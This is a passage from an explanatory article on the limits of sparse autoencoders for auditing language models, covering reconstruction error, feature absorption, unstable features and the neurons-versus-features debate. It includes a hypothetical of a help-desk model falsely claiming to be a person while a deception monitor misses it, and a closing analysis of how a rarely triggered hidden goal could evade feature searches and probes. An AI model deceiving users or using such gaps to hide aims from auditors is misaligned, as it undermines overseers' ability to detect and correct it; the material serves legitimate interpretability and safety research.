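More features should eventually remove any error that comes from features the SAE hasn't learned yet. Engels and colleagues looked for signs of error from other sources in 329 public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 247,000 activations, fitting their predictions on 150,000 and testing them on the rest.

They began with the size of the error. Writing e(x) = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error, they looked for a list of weights a that made this approximation as close as possible:

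a · x ≈ ‖e(x)‖²

These linear probes reportedly explained between 70 and 95% of the variation in the size of the error, though they did worse in the first and last few layers. They picked up on more than the identity of the token, the number of active features or the length of the activation, all of which were much poorer predictors in most layers of Gemma 2 9B.

One would expect this if the error were a sum of missing features. When features point in nearly perpendicular directions, the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared strengths. If each feature is either absent or present at a fairly steady strength, a weighted sum of the numbers in x can estimate that total. Larger SAEs also mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors were predictable from one SAE to another.

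Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error itself, including its direction. They fitted a matrix B, which turns x into another list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the numbers in x. This let them divide the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e(x) − Bx

A missing feature can produce linear error. Suppose a concept has direction d and strength s on some token, and the dictionary has no feature for it. The error then contains s × d. If a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover s, B can produce this part of the error.

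The matrix predicted between 15 and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage could explain part of this, but not all of it. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the matrix only corrected for that, its output would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity was about 0.5. The researchers infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn large regions of activation space.

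Next, they added the linear prediction to the reconstruction and measured how much variance was still unexplained:

nonlinear share = 1 − (variance explained by x̂ + Bx)

In the middle layers the researchers studied most closely, the nonlinear share of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was about the same. Almost all of the improvement came from a smaller linear error. In other layers the nonlinear share fell somewhat, so the constant share may be specific to middle layers, though the researchers had few SAEs to compare in those other layers.

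An SAE's encoder can cause nonlinear error even when the language model's activity is simple. Suppose the model contains only one concept and the SAE has found it with a single feature, but the encoder subtracts 0.5 from the concept's strength and replaces negative results with 0. When the true strength is 0, 1 or 2, the reconstruction is 0, 0.5 or 1.5, so the error is 0, 0.5 or 0.5. The best single multiplier for predicting these errors from the strength is 0.3, which gives 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The remaining differences of 0.2 and −0.1 count as nonlinear error.

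Engels and colleagues tested whether this kind of mistake accounted for the real nonlinear error by keeping the dictionary and using a better method to choose the strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear share barely changed, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause.

They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, starting from an SAE for which the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. These results fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but they don't show that it contains none, and the differences between the two new SAEs are small.

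This part of the error might instead contain concepts that don't lie along single directions, such as the days of the week, which models can represent in a circle. Some of it seems to have structure that a single SAE misses, since SAEs on the components feeding into the same layer could predict 4 to 14% of it. Putting either part of the error back into Gemma 2 9B improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the error isn't harmless noise.

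### Does the error do more harm than noise?

A reconstruction could have a large error and still preserve the model's behaviour, if the error lay in directions that later layers ignore. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, found the reverse in GPT-2 small. The post compares each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. It measures the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence:

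KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the original probability of a token, q is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over every possible next token. KL divergence detects changes that the loss can miss, because two predictions may assign the same probability to the correct token but different probabilities to the other tokens.

In the residual stream, reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random points did. Shrinkage did not cause this gap, since rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation on only one token, so it did not depend on errors building up across a text. Many reconstructions were no worse than a random point, but others were far worse.

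One explanation Gurnee considered is that comparing SAE errors with random changes is unfair. If a model has 1,000 dimensions and mostly ignores 500 of them, a random change puts about half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. An SAE error of the same size may fall almost entirely in the other 500.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with a more realistic baseline. They moved the activation along the difference between two other activations, rather than in a random direction. Most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, the SAE errors did almost exactly as much damage as the new baseline, though the match was worse in some other layers.

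This reply helps explain the errors, but they are still just as important. An SAE error changes the model's predictions about as much as a shift of the same size in a direction where real activations vary. If those directions affect the predictions because they represent things, the error is likely to affect represented content too. However, artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation worked almost as well as real ones in the baseline, so the result does not show that the errors consist of particular concepts.

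Moving along a feature's direction always had more effect than moving in a purely random direction, as earlier work had found. But compared with the new, realistic baseline, the effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it used per token.

A related experiment built artificial activations out of features. A small change to a real activation usually makes little difference to the model's output, which begins to change only once the activation has moved far enough. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that their artificial activations had no such stable region around them, even when they matched statistical and geometric properties of the features. The researchers conclude that real activations are not simply "bags of SAE latents". How features occur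 together, or something outside the features, also affects how the model responds.

### Removing the error from a working circuit

General measures of prediction can't show whether the error matters to a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how models match a verb to its subject, which is easy to score. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural.

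The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M and treated each feature, and each layer's reconstruction error, as a separate part of the model. They kept the parts with the largest estimated effect on the verb, called the circuit, and replaced everything else with its average value. They then scored the circuit by

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every part has its average value. A circuit that performs as well as the whole model scores 1.

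Circuits with fewer than 100 parts explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But these small circuits included error terms, which are the activity the SAE features fail to capture. Removing the errors in the residual stream "severely disrupts the model", in the researchers' words, although SAE errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance. Removing the errors in other components did less damage.

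The features were also necessary. When Marks and colleagues removed a few important parts of the circuit and left all the errors in place, the model could no longer do the task, so the errors did not contain a complete second copy of the mechanism. Comparing features with errors also somewhat favors the errors, because a feature supplies one number, while an error term is a full-length activation that can carry many pieces of information at once.

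Later tests on Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model, gave a similar result. Researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word of each sentence with their averages, in all but the last two of the model's 26 layers, and faithfulness fell from 1 to 0.13. They then left the errors at their averages but restored the 25 most important features at each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths, and faithfulness rose to around 0.8.

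Much of the errors' contribution therefore seems to pass through features in later layers. An SAE may show that a model represents a plural subject at layer 18 without showing how the model arrived at that representation. If the same is true of deception, an auditor might see a deception feature fire late in the model and find nothing in the earlier features to explain why.

Replacing the error with one from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number (singular instead of plural, or the reverse) pushed Gemma towards the other verb form, which suggests that the errors contain information about the sentence. The model's failure when the errors are removed could still be partly due to the later layers receiving unfamiliar activations.

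### Concepts spread over several layers

Some of the unexplained activity may represent features that are only partly computed at the layer being studied. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition, meaning that several layers represent them jointly. Training puts little pressure on a model to confine a concept to one layer, as long as the layers together produce the right result.

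For example, suppose later layers use a concept only once its strength reaches 6, and layer 10 adds 2 and layer 11 adds 4. A dictionary trained on layer 11's output can learn the complete feature. One trained on layer 10's output receives only a strength of 2, so if its threshold is 3, it will set the feature to zero and leave this early contribution in the error.

An SAE trained on the residual stream can capture what earlier layers have built together, but not what later layers add. A bigger dictionary at the same layer would not help it capture those later additions.

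Anthropic's proposed remedy is a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers many layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define the strength of its features by

f(x) = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗ xₗ + b)

where xₗ is the activation at layer l, Eₗ is the encoder for that layer, and b is the list of encoder biases. Each feature has one strength for the whole model but a separate direction at every layer, so the same feature can point different ways as it moves through the model.

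A crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 ordinary SAEs, one for each layer, with the same total number of features, because it didn't have to learn the same concept again at every layer. But when the compute budget was large, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

Most of its features were strongest at one layer, often fading gradually before and after it, and their directions drifted from layer to layer. This is consistent with layers building a feature together, but Lindsey and colleagues caution that one layer could produce the whole feature and the next amplify it. Distinguishing the two would require tracing how the model computes the feature.

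Crosscoders may also combine information across layers less than they appear to. According to *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, the directions of a standard crosscoder's features are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature fires. *fmxcoders* concludes that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features, and proposes a new design.

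Anthropic has also used cross-layer transcoders, which read the activation at one layer and predict what that layer and later ones will add. They make it easier to trace a short causal chain between features, but the chain may omit steps that the model takes, a risk that Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge for crosscoders used this way. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages such mistakes and reports signs of them in real language models. A dictionary that covers every layer could therefore leave less of the activity unexplained and still misrepresent how the model produced it.

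## Do the features match the units the model itself uses?

SAE features only loosely match the units a language model computes with, and researchers disagree about what those units are. A feature can fail to activate on examples that plainly fit its label, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features. Partly random SAEs score nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. Features can still help an auditor, but an inactive "deception" feature is weak evidence that the model is being honest, even if the SAE reconstructs the activation well. Since October 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have argued that the model's own neurons are easier to understand than most of the field believed, which would make SAEs less necessary.

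### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. A mathematics feature, for example, may split into features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this feature splitting in *A is for Absorption*, using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with capital "L".

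Chanin and colleagues detected splits by training probes that could use only a few features. If a probe with two features recognises a letter much better than a probe with one, the feature for that letter has probably split. Adding the second feature raised the score sharply for L but not for N. They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both halves are easy to find. An auditor would still have to find all the pieces of a split deception feature before relying on them.

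The more serious problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one has taken over its role. To look for it, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for a new word. They recorded the activation on that word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then picked the SAE feature closest to each probe and compared the two by their F1 scores:

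F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of matching words on which it fires. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

Feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the "starts with S" probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

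Removing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took out the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, which the SAE had stored in a feature that nobody would have labelled as a letter detector. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

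The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Most words starting with S produce p, and "short" produces p + c. The table compares the dictionary a researcher would want with one with absorption.

| | Dictionary without absorption | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" feature | p | p |
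| Direction of the "short" feature | c | p + c |
| Features that fire on "short" | both | only "short" |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower loss. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If its row for the general feature is p − c, the feature has a strength of 1 on most S-words and 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with the same structure. The general feature was present in 25% of samples and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned the absorbing dictionary, which at these frequencies lowers the average penalty for the two features from 0.30λ to 0.27λ. When they let the features occur independently, the SAE learned both correctly.

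### A hypothetical lie about identity

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when people need a feature to track a behaviour such as deception completely. A monitor that relies on such a feature could fail.

Suppose a model has a general direction p for deception and a more specific direction c for machines posing as people. Such posing is always deceptive, so c never occurs without p. An SAE trained on this model has absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The model, now working on a company's help desk, tells a customer that it is Anna from the Leeds office.

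| Situation | Activation | "Deception" feature | "Machine posing as a person" feature | Probe along p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | neither direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forged invoice | p | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "I'm Anna from Leeds" | p + c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A monitor that raises an alarm when the "deception" feature's activation exceeds 0.5 could catch a forged invoice but miss a lie about identity. Its developers could test it on a thousand forgeries, find no mistakes, and still not know that it misses other kinds of deception.

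Suppressing the feature would be misleading as well, because it is already at zero during the lie and turning it off changes nothing. The direction p still reaches the later layers through the specific feature, but a researcher might conclude that the model's representation of deception plays no part. A search for "deception" might not find the specific feature either, since its automated label might be something like "chatbots and customer service".

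This example assumes that the model has a general direction for deception, which is uncertain because probes trained on one kind of lie detected others so poorly. If there is no such direction, there is nothing to absorb, and the deception feature may be inactive for a simpler reason. Absorption is therefore only one possible explanation for the inactive deception features in the Secret Agenda game. Researchers could test it as Chanin and colleagues tested "short", by checking whether a narrower feature adds to the probe's direction and whether removing that contribution changes the model's behaviour. This would require a reliable probe for deception, which might make the SAE feature unnecessary.

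### Training the same SAE twice

If a model had a definite set of units and SAEs found them, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same features, and at some point those features should not be divisible any further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) challenges the second expectation. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), this work shows that a "meta SAE" can decompose an SAE's features into more specific ones. For example, a feature for romance scams might split into love, money and deceit, and it would then be unclear whether the model uses the combined feature or its parts.

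Paulo and Belrose tested the first expectation by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random initialization. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

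Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, using smaller SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirm that such SAEs are more stable than TopK ones.

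Many of the features that did not recur were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE fired on small groups of characters inside longer, often non-English words.

These percentages probably exaggerate how much the SAEs disagree about the information in the activations. If one SAE has a single feature for the letter L and another has separate features for uppercase and lowercase, at least one feature will lack a counterpart, even though both SAEs can represent the letter. But auditors usually search by feature, and the rarest features were the least likely to recur, so whether a dictionary contains a feature for an unusual kind of deception may depend partly on chance. Training several SAEs would make it more likely that at least one contains it.

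Comparisons between public SAEs can understate how much features depend on the random seed used to start training. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in its public Gemma 2 collection from the same seed, so features that recur across those SAEs might not recur in SAEs started from other seeds.

### Random features with good scores

Researchers rarely know a model's true units, so they judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues ask whether these tests can distinguish a good set of features from a bad one. Explained variance could not on their artificial data, where most SAE designs scored well on it but missed nearly all of the known directions. This happened even though the researchers had set the number of features and the average number active at once to the correct values, which nobody knows for a real model.

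In an easier version, where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, closely matched 3 out of 3,200 directions while explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be a reason to prefer TopK, although its features were less consistent between runs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

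The researchers then turned to real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when each feature fires.
- **Frozen encoder.** The patterns that make features fire stay random, apart from their thresholds, and the SAE learns the directions.
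- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table gives the main results.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from its best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

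In the editing test, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for one city with those for another. For example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

These results don't show that SAE features are random, because every baseline trains the parts that are not frozen. The near-ties on explained variance and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can still change substantially. A direction can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, so it can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. A similarity of 0.12 was enough for the "short" feature to carry the information about the word's first letter.

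The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. With a frozen decoder or encoder, explained variance fell to about 0.6, and editing scores were about 0.57 to 0.63. Only around 30% of the features with random firing patterns had label scores above 0.7. But in one comparison, a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at recognising concepts, and both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

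A good label, a good probing score or a successful edit therefore doesn't establish that a feature is one of the model's own units. Researchers have relied on the same kinds of evidence for deception features. Clamping the sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model flatter people, but a direction that only partly overlaps with whatever the model uses could have had the same effect. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, and propose that new SAE designs should have to beat the baselines clearly.

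### Features of a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers. They scored automated labels for a sample of features from each SAE.

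In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random input, so the model had no consistent signal for any word. The scores then fell to near chance.

The control suggests that random models do so well because text is already sparse. Most words appear rarely, and a random network gives related outputs each time the same word appears. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for that word even though the network has learned nothing about its meaning. A random model could presumably have a feature that fires on the word "lied" and gets an excellent label, but the model would have no concept of lying, let alone an aim.

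The features did differ in how many distinct tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on a given token, and the sum runs over all tokens. A feature that fires only on "lied" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, features mostly stuck to one or a few tokens and did not become more complex with depth.

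Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, as the researchers say, but it gives a reason to take some of the Claude 3 Sonnet features more seriously than others. For example, the treacherous-turn feature fired on texts with few words in common, and a random network would be unlikely to group such texts together.

### Other designs and more modest claims

One response to these problems is to build better SAEs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first features, then a larger group, and finally the whole dictionary:

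reconstruction loss = average of Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. This discourages absorption, as the example of "short" shows. Suppose that the smallest group contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the general feature fires on "short", that group's error is c, with a squared length of 1. If it stays silent, the error is p + c, with a squared length of 2. Silence now costs 1 and saves only 0.59λ, and λ was 0.00003 in Chanin and colleagues' artificial experiment.

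The protection depends on the general feature being in an early group, and early groups tend to hold common concepts. A feature for a moderately rare kind of deception might come late in the order and lose cases to a more specific feature in the same group. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' test. They found slightly more of the moderately common directions than the other two, but missed some of the most common ones. The test was poorly suited to showing their main advantage, though, because its directions occurred independently and had no hierarchy.

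*Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the feature hierarchy itself. It measures absorption and splitting with the first-letter test, and counts a letter as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The test is convenient because every word has a known first letter. An SAE that passes it could still absorb deception features, whose hierarchy nobody knows.

Another response is to stop requiring that features be the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of several ways to divide them into categories. For example, one dictionary might divide deception by method, such as forgery or omission, and another by motive, and an auditor could learn something from either.

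A commenter on the forum post *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* takes a similar view. The commenter would have expected simpler methods, such as finding the directions along which activations vary most, to work better than they do, and so thinks the success of sparsity reveals something about the model. This would hold even if the features are not fundamental, just as Newtonian physics is not fundamental to a particle physicist.

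OpenAI's toxic persona feature helped explain a model's malicious behaviour, and it would have done so even if another SAE had divided the same activity differently. But an auditor who finds no feature for a hidden aim can't conclude that the model has no such aim, because the SAE may have divided the model's activity in a way that left the aim without its own feature.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

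Nick Cammarata gives a more radical reply in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers should not have abandoned neurons and that the field misread the evidence for superposition. He calls this view a working hypothesis. He earlier helped find some of the evidence he now rejects, and he works at Goodfire, whose SAE dashboard the Secret Agenda researchers used.

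The best-known confusing neuron, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. He also retrained the model with an improved architecture, keeping the size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% of those in the new model's last layer. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of combining unrelated things. Superposition would predict more unrelated combinations in smaller models.

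Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An apparent mixture of meanings is often one meaning that has spread by small steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

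*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%. If loss falls by about 11% with every tenfold increase in training compute, the rise is equivalent to losing a little over 40% of the compute. GPT-4 lost the equivalent of 90% of its training compute when it ran on an SAE's reconstructions at a single layer. The comparison is rough, because the remaining neurons keep their exact values and far more neurons are active than is usual for SAE features.

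AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when it had to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text. Given a neuron's description, the same model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some have several unrelated roles.

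### How far the neuron results go

The strongest quantitative criticism concerns how many neurons a model needs on each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A complete account of what the largest model does on a single token would therefore be very long, even if every neuron had a clear description.

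Tigges and colleagues had also left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent clarity came from how the models sort tokens before they reach the experts. Inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this applies to the model Goodfire studied.

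Superposition could be common even if every neuron were clear. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas. If 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the total, the largest Gemma model has about 1.3 million. Each neuron adds its own direction to a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so many of those directions must overlap. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on the residual stream, where overlapping directions still need to be separated despite Goodfire's results.

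The choice of test text also matters. Telling relevant passages from random text is fairly easy, and a neuron described as "deception", like an SAE feature, could do it while responding only to discussions of deception. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on unfamiliar patterns, jailbreaks and system prompts, because interpretability is supposed to warn of behaviour that nobody expected.

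Other researchers were sceptical of the broader claim. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of the *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata himself says that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

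Some support comes from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both a password-cracking program and the Gospels. In both cases it added "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. The neuron's automated label did not mention this. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

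In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had similarly done less well than linear probes.

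Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features as candidates for the model's own units, because the model computes them and their number doesn't depend on a researcher's choice or a random seed. But a single neuron need not correspond to a whole fact or intention. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor looking for a goal might also have to examine many neurons together, without knowing in advance which ones are involved.

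## Could a goal be hidden in the unexplained part or spread over many features?

A goal could escape a search of SAE features in several ways, some of them unrelated to how much activity the features leave unexplained. A goal that shapes a model's everyday behaviour would be hard to hide from every method, because it would be active often and researchers could look for it with probes and behavioural tests as well. A goal that becomes active only in rare situations is much harder to find, and most of the reassuring arguments don't apply to it. A complete account of a model's parts would in principle settle the question, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from seeking one.

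### The argument

The worry rests on three premises:

1. If a model pursues a goal, something in its weights or activity produces the behaviour.
2. SAE features leave out some of the activity, and their labels may not reveal what the rest is for.
3. Whatever produces the behaviour could lie in the part that the features leave out, or in many features whose labels give no hint of it.

It follows that an auditor who finds no worrying feature can't conclude that the model has no worrying goal.

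The first premise is hard to deny, though the "something" doesn't have to be a separate part of the model. The second is well supported. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) adds that an SAE could capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

The third premise only states a possibility, so the argument doesn't make a hidden goal likely. It limits how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find such a goal a quarter of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

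(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

If the search would find a hidden goal 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists to 1.1%. The search's success rate depends heavily on where the goal is.

### How a small component can matter

Explained variance is based on squared lengths, which makes small components look smaller than they are. Suppose an activation has a length of 100, and one component, at right angles to the rest, makes up 1% of the squared length. The activation's squared length is 10,000, so the component's squared length is 100 and its length is 10, a tenth of the total. By the same rule, a component with 35% of the squared length has 59% of the length.

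Whether a length of 10 is enough to matter depends on what later layers do with it. If a later neuron reads exactly along this direction, the other 99% of the squared length contributes nothing to its reading. Real directions overlap, but in a space with 4,000 dimensions, an arrow of length 100 pointing in a random direction would typically contribute only about

100 / √4,000 ≈ 1.6

A neuron with a threshold of 5 could therefore switch on when the component was present and usually stay off when it wasn't. Real activations aren't random, so the interference could be worse.

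Engels and colleagues found that SAE error affects the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size. But they measured an average over ordinary text, so a small component of the error could matter a great deal in one kind of conversation and barely affect that average.

### A goal that is rarely active

Suppose an SAE has learned a feature for a goal, and the feature fires once in 100 million tokens. In the sample of 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead features, it would fire 0.1 times on average. If its firings are independent, the chance that it doesn't fire at all is

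e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

A feature this rare would probably count as dead, along with about 22 million others in the researchers' largest dictionary. They would need about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

Clustered firings are even easier to miss. If the feature fires on 100 tokens of one conversation and then not again for 10 billion tokens, a check over 10 million tokens has about a 99.9% chance of missing it.

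An SAE may well have no feature for a goal that is active on only one token in 100 million. If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found between a concept's frequency and the size of the dictionary holds here, an SAE would need roughly 100 million working features to have an even chance of learning one for the goal. The omission wouldn't be visible in the explained variance, because leaving out a component that makes up 1% of the squared length on one token in 100 million adds only one ten-billionth to the average error.

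There are good replies to the hidden-goal argument, but they mostly depend on the goal being active often. A goal that influences one answer in 100 will influence 10,000 of a million answers, which gives researchers many examples in which to notice a pattern. They would not have that many examples of a goal that is active only in a rare situation.

Linear probes have an advantage over features here because they read the whole activation. With w for the probe's weights, its reading is

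w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

The second term is the probe's reading of the reconstruction error, so a probe can detect something the SAE doesn't capture. But the probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has examples of an aim that hasn't yet appeared in a model's behaviour. Researchers could train the probe on similar aims in other models or situations, but the poor transfer between different kinds of lie suggests that this may not work well.

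A model can check for an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal while leaving almost no trace until the opportunity arrives. For example, a neuron that detects a trigger can stay at or near zero on all other text, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream until the trigger appears. If the model reasons about its aim, however, the repeated checking does seem likely to leave traces.

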